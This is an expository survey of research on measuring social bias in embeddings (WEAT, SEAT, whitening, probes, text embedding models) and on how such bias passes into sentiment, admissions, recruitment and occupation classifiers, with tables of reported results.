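May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word from WEAT's lists into several short templates that have as little meaning of their own as possible. The resulting sentences include "This is Katie" and "Jamel is here" for names, "There is love" for pleasant words and "This is evil" for unpleasant ones. The encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

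Researchers can use sentences to test for bias about groups that have no one-word name, such as African Americans. But tests that used first names gave significant results more often than tests that used group names.

The templates also affect the statistics. Each word appears in several sentences, and the permutation test treats every sentence as a separate item. More items make a small p-value easier to reach, even though "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" are hardly independent evidence. This might explain why May and colleagues found more significant associations with sentences than with single words, while single words tended to give larger effect sizes.

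### Seven encoders in 2019

May and colleagues tested seven encoders. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder are designed to produce sentence vectors. The researchers had to choose a pooling method for ELMo, GPT and BERT, the newest at the time. They averaged ELMo's token vectors, and used the last token's vector from GPT and the summary token's vector from BERT.

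The table gives effect sizes for the sentence versions of four tests. A positive number means the association was in the stereotypical direction. An asterisk marks results significant at the 1% level after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Encoder | Flowers or insects; pleasant or unpleasant | European American or African American names; pleasant or unpleasant | Male or female names; career or family | "Angry Black woman" stereotype |
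|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 1.56* | 0.52* | 1.74* | 0.62* |
| InferSent | 1.65* | 1.07* | 1.69* | 0.98* |
| GenSen | 1.22* | 0.97* | 1.63* | 1.05* |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38* | 0.32 | 0.83* | −0.19 |
| ELMo | 0.42* | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT | 0.81* | 0.19 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| BERT | 0.62* | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.17 |

The last column tests a stereotype of Black women as loud and angry, which separate tests of race and gender could miss. It compares how close Black and white women's first names are to adjectives that scholars have used to describe the stereotype, and to the opposites of those adjectives. The association was clear in the first three encoders.

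The newest encoders look almost free of bias, but they also did poorly on the control test with flowers and insects. With single words, the effect sizes for flowers and insects were −0.03 for ELMo, 0.20 for GPT and 0.22 for BERT, and none was significant. If the test barely detects an encoder's association of flowers with pleasantness, its failure to separate two groups of names is weak evidence that the encoder is unbiased. SEAT assumes that similar sentences have summary vectors that are close together, but BERT was trained to predict missing words and to judge whether one passage followed another, not to produce such vectors.

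Placing names in sentence templates lowered the effect size for averaged GloVe. The effect size for African American and European American names was 1.41 for the names alone and 0.52 for the same names in sentences, although the underlying word vectors were identical. Averaging a name with words such as "this" and "here" probably adds differences between sentences that are unrelated to race, which increases the standard deviation by which the test divides.

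May and colleagues also tested for a "double bind" that the psychologist Madeline Heilman and colleagues had reported in people's judgements. People tend to see a woman in a job typically held by men as less likable than a similar man if she clearly succeeds, and as less competent if her success is ambiguous. To test for the first bias, the researchers compared sentences such as "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills" with "The engineer is likable" and its opposites. For the second, they shortened the sentence about Katie to "Katie is an engineer" and used words for competence instead of likability.

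Effect sizes for likability ranged from −0.90 for ELMo to 1.33 for InferSent, and none of the engineer sentences gave a significant result after the correction. The only significant results came from control sentences about competence that didn't mention engineers, with effect sizes of 0.79 for averaged GloVe and 0.83 for GenSen. Those two encoders associated women's names less with competence than men's names regardless of the job, which is a gender bias but not a double bind.

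### Why a low score doesn't clear an encoder

Some of the p-values made May and colleagues doubt the test itself. One test pairs mathematics and the arts with male and female words, and another does the same with science and the arts. Since the two are similar, they should give similar results, and for averaged GloVe they did. But for BERT, the p-values for the sentence versions were 0.00001 and 0.14, and for GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001.

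ELMo's results were even odder. Three of the tests compare African American and European American names using progressively shorter word lists. Shorter lists give a test less power, so the p-values should rise, but ELMo's fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can show that a bias is present but not that it is absent. They also warned that a positive result may not extend beyond the words and templates tested. They suggested that the odd results may arise because the templates add more meaning to the encoders' vectors than they seem to, or because cosine similarity is a poor way to compare those vectors.

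In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) showed that a low score can depend on which vector is tested. They kept the same sentences but used the vector for the name or other word of interest instead of the vector for the whole sentence. In the smaller of two versions of BERT, this raised the effect size for the association of men's names with careers and women's with family from −0.74 to 0.67. In GPT, it lowered the effect size for men's and women's names and stereotyped occupations from 1.74 to 0.10.

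Even the same test can give different results when repeated. The sentence test on careers and family gave 0.35 for GPT in May and colleagues' paper and 1.04 in Tan and Celis's, though both teams used the last token's vector. Their results agree for ELMo and averaged GloVe, so the discrepancy probably comes from a difference in how the teams ran GPT.

More recent work supports the doubts about cosine similarity. In many models, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property known as anisotropy. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If each gains a third coordinate of 10, their similarity rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, though the distance between them is unchanged. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors was 0.06 for word2vec, 0.82 for BERT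 and 0.997 for GPT-2.

If anisotropy squeezed all the cosines together evenly, the effect size would be unaffected, because the gap between the groups and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The trouble is that it can affect some groups of words more than others. Ono and colleagues correct for this with a transformation called whitening:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average of a large sample of the model's vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Subtracting μ removes what all the vectors share. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) then rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.

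The researchers ran the ten standard association tests on seven models, with and without whitening. For the transformer models, they averaged each word's vectors from up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. This method differs from SEAT but relies on the same cosines. Whitening changed whether the result was significant in 22 of the 70 cases, with 12 associations losing significance and 10 gaining it. In GPT-2, weapons were more closely associated with pleasantness than musical instruments were before whitening, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05 in the expected direction.

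Eight of the 12 associations that disappeared were in tests of race, including all three race tests on BERT. Some gender associations, by contrast, became stronger. In a version of BERT that its makers had trained further to produce sentence embeddings, the association between mathematics and men rose from 0.47 to 1.18.

For GPT-2, the whitened results are probably more trustworthy than the unwhitened ones, because whitening raised the correlation between the model's cosines and people's ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62. They may not be for the sentence-embedding version of BERT, where whitening lowered the correlation with ratings of sentence similarity from 0.84 to 0.79. The unwhitened test may also be a better guide to the behaviour of a search engine that ranks texts by unwhitened cosines, because the engine will reproduce any distortions in those cosines.

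### Encoding a group and stereotyping it

An embedding encodes gender if a program can identify from the vector which gender a text refers to. It encodes a stereotype if it also links a gender to something else, such as a job, when the text makes no such link. Studies often report both as "bias", but an embedding can encode gender without encoding stereotypes.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how medical a text is and one for gender, with positive values for men and negative values for women. "He is a nurse" might be (0.9, 0.5) and "She is a nurse" (0.9, −0.5). If "The nurse is here" is (0.9, 0), the embedding encodes gender perfectly and has no stereotype about nurses. If it is (0.9, −0.3), the embedding represents the nurse as a woman even though the sentence doesn't state a gender.

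Encoding gender is often desirable. A translation program must distinguish "he" from "she", and a search for women's health services should find texts about women. Encoding gender becomes a risk when a decision should ignore it, as in the admissions experiment described earlier. When Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other gender cues from the applications before embedding them, a new probe for gender still reached an AUC of 81.2%. This result doesn't show that the embeddings associated women with weaker applications.

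A probe's score also depends heavily on the texts. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes on the internal vectors of six openly available language models. When every sentence contained an explicit cue, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC was about 1.0. They show that this falls predictably as fewer texts contain a cue. Suppose that, given one text from each group, the probe almost always ranks them correctly if either contains a cue and can only guess otherwise. If a share α of the texts contain a cue, the highest possible AUC is then:

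AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

When 30% of the texts contain a cue, 49% of pairs have no cue in either text. The probe gets half of those pairs right by chance, so its AUC can't exceed about 0.755. Only the texts have changed, not the model or its vectors. In a small sample with few cues, a probe may do no better than chance even when the model separates "he" from "she" perfectly. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". May and colleagues gave much the same warning about SEAT.

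Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, studied both gender encoding and gender stereotyping in a Dutch version of BERT that they trained from scratch. They first trained a linear classifier to tell masculine from feminine words by their vectors in ordinary sentences. The classifier was right more than 92% of the time, including on words it hadn't seen in training, so the model clearly encoded gender.

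They then applied this classifier to job titles in 5,148 simple sentences, such as the Dutch for "The woman is a director". Each sentence states the person's gender, so a model that fully used this information would put "director" on the female side in that sentence and on the male side in "The man is a director". The job title's vector matched the stated gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype, as measured by Dutch employment statistics, but in only 43.7% of those that went against it.

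Part of this comes from Dutch grammar. Many job titles have a feminine form with its own ending and an unmarked form that was historically masculine but is now used for everyone. When a sentence about a woman used the unmarked form, the job title's vector was on the female side 60% of the time for jobs held mostly by women and 9% of the time for jobs held mostly by men. The grammatical form is the same in both cases, which suggests the difference comes from the stereotype. The model may have stored the woman's gender elsewhere in the sentence's vectors, but a program that relied on the job title's vector would usually get her gender wrong.

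### Gender associations in text embedding models

Companies now mostly use models built to embed whole texts, and these also contain gender associations. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) compared nine models on nearly 60 occupations. They scored how much more strongly each model associated an occupation with "woman" than with "man", and with "girl" than with "boy". Many results matched familiar stereotypes, with the models tending to associate nurses and homemakers more with the female words, and managers and captains more with the male ones.

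The models differed on much of the rest. Meta's Llama 2 linked every occupation, even construction worker, more strongly with women, while Google's BERT linked most with men. In a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, "sheriff" was among the occupations most strongly linked with women. The size of the strongest female association also varied, at about 0.035 in AI21's model (for nurses), 0.15 in Amazon's (secretaries) and 0.20 in Cohere's (homemakers).

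Some of these differences may have little to do with stereotypes. If the vector for "woman" is closer to words in general than the vector for "man" is, every occupation will seem to lean female, as in Llama 2. WEAT avoids this problem by comparing two groups of target words, so a shift that affects both groups equally cancels out. The sizes of the differences are also hard to compare between models whose cosines are spread over different ranges. Two of the nine models were also odd choices, because Meta built Llama 2 to generate text rather than embed it, and the Beijing model is the Chinese-language version but was tested with English words.

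Even within a single model, the measured gender bias depended on the choice of words. In Cohere's model, "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" were closer to "man" than to "woman" but closer to "girl" than to "boy". A tester who used only one of those pairs would have reported a bias toward one gender without seeing that the other pair reversed it.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran an association test on two newer embedding models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3. For targets, they drafted 40 job advertisements with a chatbot and then edited them. Half used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Earlier research on human readers found that agentic wording weakens women's sense that they would belong in a job. The attributes were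 male and female words from the original WEAT, such as "son" and "daughter".

| Part of the advertisement | Effect size in Gemma | Effect size in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Full description | 1.01 | 1.45 |

In all four results, the agentic advertisements were significantly more associated with the male words than the communal ones were. But the agentic advertisements were for jobs such as regional director, and the communal ones were for jobs such as patient care coordinator. The embeddings may therefore reflect stereotypes about the jobs as much as about the wording. A tester could separate the two by writing an agentic and a communal advertisement for the same job.

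Kitahara and Yamaguchi also say that the communal advertisements must, by construction, be closer to the female words than to the male ones. That doesn't follow from the effect size, which only compares the two groups of advertisements with each other. Both groups could be closer to the male words.

In the same study, six chat models rated how well jobs suited invented candidates. For women, the average rating was 6.72 out of 10 for agentic advertisements and 7.53 for communal ones. For men, the averages were 6.85 and 7.11. The researchers treat the embedding results as indirect support for this finding, because the chat models and the embedding models were different.

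### Names, racial descriptors and search rankings

Other studies change one detail of a text and measure how much the embedding changes. This tests whether a model is sensitive to a name or a racial label, but doesn't by itself show a stereotype. In the bird stories mentioned earlier, the largest gap came from an open question-answering model, which gave the two Alejandro stories a similarity of 0.907 and the two stories about feeding the bird 0.579. Only Google's Gemini model rated the feeding stories as more similar, and only slightly, at 0.864 compared with 0.848 for the Alejandro stories.

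When Manchanda and Shivaswamy swapped names in summaries of books, the average similarity between versions ranged from 0.693 to 0.890, much as it had for films. It stayed below 1 even when all the replacement names came from the same country, so much of the effect probably comes from changing the name at all rather than from the ethnicity it suggests. Searching for documents about a particular person requires this sensitivity to names, but it is a problem when a program compares two job applicants' essays.

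Dutta (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, tested racial labels directly in a simulated search of police reports. He used a chatbot to write 50 short reports, of which 20 described violent crimes, 20 described property crimes and 10 were neutral texts such as witness reports. Each report had five versions, one that didn't mention race and four that described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Six models embedded the reports and 20 queries such as "Who assaulted someone?", and Dutta ranked the reports for each query by cosine similarity. All six models date from early 2024 or before, though companies still use some of them.

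Adding "White" made no significant difference to the scores, which shows that an extra word doesn't lower the score by itself. Adding "Asian" or "Hispanic" lowered the scores significantly for all three types of report, and adding "Black" lowered them for both types of crime. Dutta suggests that the models treat White as the default, so only the other labels add information.

The shifts were consistent but tiny. The largest effect, for "Asian" in property crimes, was 0.068 standard deviations, below the usual 0.2 threshold for a small effect. Small shifts can still matter in a search, where the order of the results determines which reports a busy investigator reads. The table shows each model's score gap and rank displacement. The score gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average similarity among the five versions. The rank displacement is the average number of places a report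 moved when a racial label was added.

| Model | Score gap | Rank displacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |

The two measures rank the models very differently. OpenAI's older model, ada-002, has the smallest gap in similarity scores but the largest displacement, probably because its scores are so close together that a tiny change moves a report past many others. When choosing a model for a search system, it is therefore better to look at the ranks, since a small score gap can be misleading.

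The displacements are also somewhat inflated, because all five versions of each report were ranked in the same list. Unless there are ties, the four versions with a racial label must take four different places around the one without, so their average displacement is at least 1.5 even if the model barely reacts to race. The 1.82 for text-embedding-3-small is close to that minimum. A real archive would contain only one version of each report, so the displacement there could be quite different.

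These results don't show that the models link Black people with violent crime. Such a stereotype should make a report about a Black suspect more similar to a query about assault, but the similarity fell. It also fell in neutral texts, though not significantly for "Black", and the shifts were smallest for violent crimes. Dutta worries that investigators would see too many White suspects and overlook others. Ranking reports this way would be unfair, but a stereotype of Black criminality would cause a different harm.

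### Where the gender signal travels in a search model

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, looked inside five small, open search models to find out why changing a gendered word changes a document's score. They used 118 search queries for which gender should not matter. Each query had a relevant and an irrelevant document, both written in male, female and neutral versions.

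The researchers' main technique, activation patching, compares two versions of a document that differ in one word. They run the model on both versions, copy the model's internal numbers at one point in the first run into the same point in the second, and measure how much the score changes. If the score shifts most of the way to the first version's score, the numbers at that point account for most of the difference between the two scores. They repeat this at each layer and token.

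The difference was already present in the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before it considers context, which are much like static word embeddings. Where the gender information went next depended on the pooling method. In a model that keeps only the summary token, it moved from the gendered word to that token in the later layers. It stayed with the gendered word in a model that averages all the tokens, where that word's vector goes into the average anyway.

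A few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, accounted for most of the effect. The strongest were in the last layer. In one of the five models, many heads each contributed a smaller share. Replacing these heads' output with an average value generally reduced the score differences.

However, the largest differences between gendered and neutral documents didn't shrink, because in those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document that says "partner" has an advantage over one that says "boyfriend" or "girlfriend" simply because it repeats the searcher's word. A test of search models that counts every such difference as gender bias will overestimate the bias.

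The same heads also paid more attention to query words when a document was relevant, so they help the model recognise good results as well as carrying gender information. In an experiment with 100 documents, Chen and colleagues made one model favour male or female documents by adding a vector to the output of these heads. They caution that this may also disturb how the model matches words.

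## How bias passes from an embedding into a classifier

The search models just described rank texts directly by their vectors. A classifier also learns from labelled examples, so bias in its decisions can come from the embedding, the labels or both. A developer needs to know which, because correcting the labels does not remove bias that came from the embedding.

### Two routes through a linear classifier

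Suppose a developer trains a linear classifier to sort words into positive and negative ones, and each word's embedding has only two numbers. The first number is near 1 for words such as "delightful" and near −1 for words such as "awful", so training gives it a large weight, say 5. The developer labels no names, but the classifier can score any vector it receives, including a name's embedding. Suppose one name has a first number of 0.2 and another has −0.1 because of the texts they appeared in. The classifier scores them 1 and −0.5, and the second score is negative because that name's embedding is nearer to those of the negative words.

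A classifier can also learn bias from its labels. Suppose a company trains a model to score job applicants, using an embedding whose first number measures skill and whose second is 1 for men and −1 for women. This embedding encodes gender but contains no stereotype. The labels are scores from past interviewers, who added a point for every man and took one away for every woman. Training gives the gender number a weight of 1, because that reproduces the interviewers' scores exactly, so a man scores two points more than an equally skilled woman. If the embedding had contained no information about gender, the model could not have learned whose scores to raise.

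### Sentiment scores for names and cuisines

*How to make a racist AI without really trying*, Robyn Speer's 2017 tutorial for ConceptNet, shows how bias can reach a classifier without biased labels. The tutorial takes the easiest option at every step. Speer took a ready-made GloVe embedding of about 1.9 million words and a well-known list of positive and negative words, then used the embedding to train a linear classifier on 90% of the list. It classified 95% of the list's remaining words correctly. A word's score is the logarithm of the odds that it is positive, so zero means that positive and negative are equally likely. "World-famous" scored 6.9 and "totalitarian" scored −10.9. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

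| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Averaging makes the differences between names look smaller than they are. Emily's sentence and Shaniqua's differ in only one word out of four, so a gap of 2.70 between the sentences means a gap of 10.8 between the names, about the same as the gap between "world-famous" and "fragile".

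Speer had run into the problem while analysing restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants kept getting lower scores for no good reason. Speer tried teaching the classifier that 800 words were neutral, but the results were much the same.

A few striking sentences could be cherry-picked, so Speer also scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. The F-value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 13.0. It would be about 1 if the groups did not differ. Still, the group accounted for only about 21% of the variation in scores, and names in the same group often differed a lot. On the white list, for example, "Megan" scored 2.16 and "Hank" 0.39.

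Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned this kind of demonstration into a measure. They trained a similar classifier on the same word list, which they trusted to be unbiased, so that they could attribute any difference between groups to the embedding. They then had it estimate the probability that each of a set of nationality or religion words was negative. Dividing each probability by their total gives each word a share, pᵢ. For t words, the measure is:

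RNSB = Σ pᵢ log(t · pᵢ)

Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) is zero when every word has the same share of the total negative probability, and it grows as that probability concentrates on a few groups. Because it uses only shares, probabilities of 1% and 3% give the same result as 30% and 90%. A high value therefore doesn't show that the classifier would call any group's name negative.

The table's accuracy and F-values come from the tutorial, and its last two columns come from Sweeney and Najafian.

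| Embedding | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-value for first names | RNSB, national origin | RNSB, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| word2vec (news) | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ConceptNet | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Word2vec looks slightly worse than GloVe when the test uses first names, and much better when the test uses nationalities or religions. A developer choosing between the two would need to know which kind of word the application will process.

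ConceptNet's embedding, which Speer helped to build, did best on every measure. Speer took its higher accuracy as evidence that racism can be reduced without losing accuracy. The embedding includes a step for removing stereotypes, but it was also built from different data than the other two, so it's unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from that step.

Averaging word scores based on GloVe was an ordinary way to analyse sentiment in 2017, but few developers would start with that method now. The tutorial is therefore better evidence of how bias passes from the embedding into the classifier than of how today's products behave.

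### Film reviews with different names attached

In *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018) used a more typical training set than a word list, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews. They converted the reviews into vectors with several pre-trained embeddings and trained a linear classifier on each set of vectors. They took the 100 shortest reviews in a separate test set and added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of each. They then compared the average scores for African American and European American names, and for men's and women's names.

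The names shifted the scores differently depending on the embedding. To check whether the reviews were responsible, Packer and colleagues also trained a classifier without a pre-trained embedding. The comparison indicated that the associations with names came from the embeddings.

Without an embedding, a classifier trained on 2,000 reviews can learn only about the words in those reviews. An embedding lets it score words it has never seen by treating them like their neighbours in the embedding. Developers with few labelled examples use pre-trained embeddings for this reason, but treating words like their neighbours also carries the embedding's bias into the classifier.

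Packer and colleagues point out that the harm depends on how a classifier is used. Someone choosing a film to watch may not care about a small shift in its predicted rating, but a company that pays actors according to their films' predicted ratings should. As one remedy, they suggest replacing every name with the same placeholder before classifying a text.

Names also affect classifiers built on newer models. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested four popular transformer classifiers already fine-tuned on labelled tweets. They replaced people's names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from various countries, making 50 random versions of each tweet per country. Moroccan names increased the number of tweets classified as angry by 60% and reduced the number classified as optimistic by 33%. British names changed these numbers by 3%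 and 1%.

The effects did not always disadvantage non-Western names. The hate-speech classifier flagged 23.5% more tweets with British names, compared with 2% more with Moroccan names. The 23.5% increase was from a small base, since the number of unflagged tweets fell by only 0.2%, which implies that the classifier originally flagged about 1% of tweets.

Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the bias comes from pre-training. They found that versions of a tweet whose names were less surprising to the pre-trained model tended to get more positive sentiment scores, though the correlation between surprise and positive sentiment was weak (−0.14). Unlike Packer and colleagues, they did not test a classifier without an embedding, so the labelled tweets may also have contributed to the bias.

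### How biased scores pass through an admissions model

In the admissions experiment described earlier, the bias came from the labels. Isley and colleagues raised men's scores and lowered women's in the training data. The text embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, so the model learned to favour men.

They also worked out how much of a distortion in the embedding should pass into the classifier. They used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles such as "Mrs.", family terms such as "daughter", and memberships in groups such as fraternities. They defined the model's bias as its average predicted score for the male versions minus its average for the female versions.

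Suppose the labels give men an average of b extra points and take b points from women. The model doesn't see an applicant's gender, but the embedding implies some probability, π, that the applicant is a man. The best prediction of the distorted label therefore includes an expected bonus of bπ − b(1 − π), or b(2π − 1). Switching an application from its female to its male version raises π and so raises the bonus. On average:

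bias with distorted labels = bias with original labels + 2b × (average π for male versions − average π for female versions)

The last bracket is 0 if the embedding contains no information about gender, so none of the added bias passes into the classifier, and 1 if the embedding identifies gender perfectly, so all of it does. Isley and colleagues estimated the bracket at 0.912 and the bias with the original labels at −0.67. For b = 2.5, the formula gives a bias of −0.67 + 5 × 0.912 = 3.89 points, on a scale from 4 to 20. The biases they measured matched the formula almost perfectly.

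The match depends on how Isley and colleagues distorted the labels. Their formula assumes that the size of the distortion depends only on gender, whereas a real admissions officer might undervalue women's technical experience but judge their essays fairly. The researchers still expect the general point to hold.

The figure of −0.67 means that the model favoured women even with the original labels. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something that admissions officers valued and that women had more often, so the model used gender as a substitute. When they added more detailed information about applicants, including their academic records, this bias almost disappeared, so the officers' scores were probably not biased against men.

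The same mechanism could explain why an internal Amazon hiring program, which the company later abandoned, penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Isley and colleagues point out that a model could learn this penalty from fair hiring records if its inputs left out relevant qualifications correlated with gender, although people usually blame biased records.

### Replacing the embedding with a rubric

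Isley and colleagues propose giving the model only information that should affect the decision. With the program's admissions staff, they drew up 396 features: 14 for the quality of the essays, 8 for work history, 39 for recommendation letters and 335 for academic performance, such as grades in microeconomics. OpenAI's GPT-5 models filled in the features from the applications. The resulting list of numbers, which the researchers call a rubric embedding, replaces the text embeddings. Each number has a known meaning, and none records gender.

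The rubric model's bias was close to zero however much the researchers distorted the labels. The groups it admitted were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. It did better than both a model trained on text with the gender cues removed and one that averaged its predictions for the male and female versions of each application.

Text embeddings predicted the distorted labels more accurately than the rubric did, but the rubric predicted the original scores more accurately. A developer who had only the distorted labels could make only the first comparison and would probably choose the text embeddings. In such a case, learning the bias raises a model's score on the usual test of accuracy.

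The experiment favours the rubric in one respect, because the researchers designed the rubric around what the officers look for and used those officers' original scores as the measure of a good applicant. A rubric might do less well in a field where experts disagree about what makes a good candidate.

A rubric also can't prevent every kind of label bias. If women are more likely to have worked in public service and the labels undervalue women, training may give public service too little weight. This would penalise women without using any information about gender. Rubrics take time and expertise to build, and they rule out uses of group membership that may be justified, such as assessing some medical risks.

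### Deleting gender words from CVs

Deleting names and pronouns takes much less work than building a rubric. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* tests how well this works with nine embedding models and 24,000 synthetic CVs, half for men and half for women. Each CV includes a short biography, a few structured facts such as education, and two suitability scores, one fair and one biased by gender. The researchers trained small neural networks on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, and used the fair scores to see which good candidates the networks missed.

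A separate network correctly identified a candidate's gender from the original biography 97% to 99.5% of the time. After names, pronouns and titles were deleted, it was still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 100 candidates with the highest fair scores in the test set were 51 women and 49 men, judging from the reported percentages. The table shows how many of them each network placed in its own top 100.

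| Embedding model | Gender accuracy after deletion | Women found, original text | Women found after deletion | Men found, original text | Men found after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 74.5% | 21 | 33 | 48 | 41 |
| GloVe | 75.7% | 18 | 31 | 48 | 40 |
| BERT | 77.4% | 20 | 34 | 45 | 40 |
| RoBERTa | 76.8% | 18 | 34 | 44 | 39 |
| MPNet | 77.0% | 19 | 34 | 45 | 40 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 75.4% | 21 | 34 | 44 | 39 |
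| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 74.9% | 20 | 32 | 45 | 41 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 80.2% | 24 | 36 | 47 | 42 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 76.6% | 21 | 35 | 46 | 38 |

Deleting the gender words greatly narrowed the gap between men and women. With GloVe, for example, the network had found 48 of the 49 best men but only 18 of the 51 best women. After the deletion, it found 40 of the men and 31 of the women, which was also more of the best candidates overall. But every network still missed a larger share of the women than of the men. Training the networks to ignore gender generally made less difference than deleting the words.

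Both before and after the deletion, OpenAI's larger model revealed gender most clearly, yet the network that used it found more qualified women than the others did. The amount of gender information in an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular classifier will discriminate. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers tuned each network separately to balance accuracy and fairness. Discussing six models for matching people with jobs, Yadav (2026) similarly argues in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* that bias in the embeddings alone doesn't prove that the resulting rankings are biased.

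Real CVs are messier than synthetic ones and contain more varied clues to gender, such as hobbies and former schools, so deletion may work less well on them.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

A classifier can treat men and women differently even when every label is correct. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. A recruiter might use such a classifier to find candidates on the web.

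"Bias in Bios" compared three classifier designs. The first used no embedding and recorded only which words a biography contained. The second averaged the fastText vectors of those words and passed the average to a linear classifier. The third was a neural network that processed the fastText vectors in order.

The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of people in it whom the classifier identifies correctly. The difference between women's and men's rates closely followed the occupation's existing gender balance. For the linear classifier with averaged embeddings, the women's rate minus the men's rate had a correlation of 0.86 with the percentage of women in the occupation. Women in mostly male jobs and men in mostly female jobs were the most likely to be missed.

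This can make an imbalance worse. If p is the share of women in an occupation, and T_w and T_m are the true positive rates for women and men, the share of women among the people correctly identified is:

p·T_w / (p·T_w + (1 − p)·T_m)

De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate this with the surgeons found by the classifier that used no embedding. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The classifier recognised 54.5% of them and 71% of the men, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. If a second program with the same rates were applied to those surgeons, the share would fall to about 9%. The researchers also ran a ten-round simulation with the neural network in which the gap in recognition rates widened as one gender became rarer, and the imbalances grew over the rounds.

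The surgeon example shows that a classifier can behave this way without an embedding, but embeddings can make it more sensitive to gender words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", leaving everything else unchanged. This changed the predicted occupation for 12.2% of biographies with averaged embeddings and 5.5% with no embedding. It changed only 4.6% with the neural network, which also uses fastText vectors, so the effect depends on how the classifier uses the vectors.

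Deleting first names, pronouns and titles narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. For averaged embeddings, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.86 to 0.71. A neural network could still identify gender from the remaining text 68.2% of the time in a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the strongest clues, and the occupation network gave more weight to "women" after the pronouns were deleted.

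De-Arteaga and colleagues then gave biographies containing "she" to an occupation network whose training data had not included the word. The network still gave "she" a large attention weight. They attribute this to the embedding, which lets a network apply what it has learned about some words to others that were not in its training data. A developer who deletes gender words from the training data therefore also needs to delete them from the texts the network later classifies.

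The gap seems to depend on how clearly the text signals gender. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a similar network on the same biographies with GloVe vectors, and the average gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 0.091. Deleting gender words lowered the gap to 0.070. Debiasing the embedding with a standard method raised it to 0.119, because removing gender from neutral words made the signal from words such as "she" clearer.

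However, a classifier can use gender without producing a gap. The occupation network gave weight to the word "women" even in jobs where it identified men and women about equally well. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the remaining gaps may partly reflect real differences, since men and women in the same occupation may have different specialities or describe themselves differently.

### Matching job titles without training a classifier

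Some classifiers assign labels without training on labelled examples. They embed the text and each possible label, then pick the labels nearest to the text. Biased training labels cannot distort their results, but anything that moves a text's vector can change the labels it receives.

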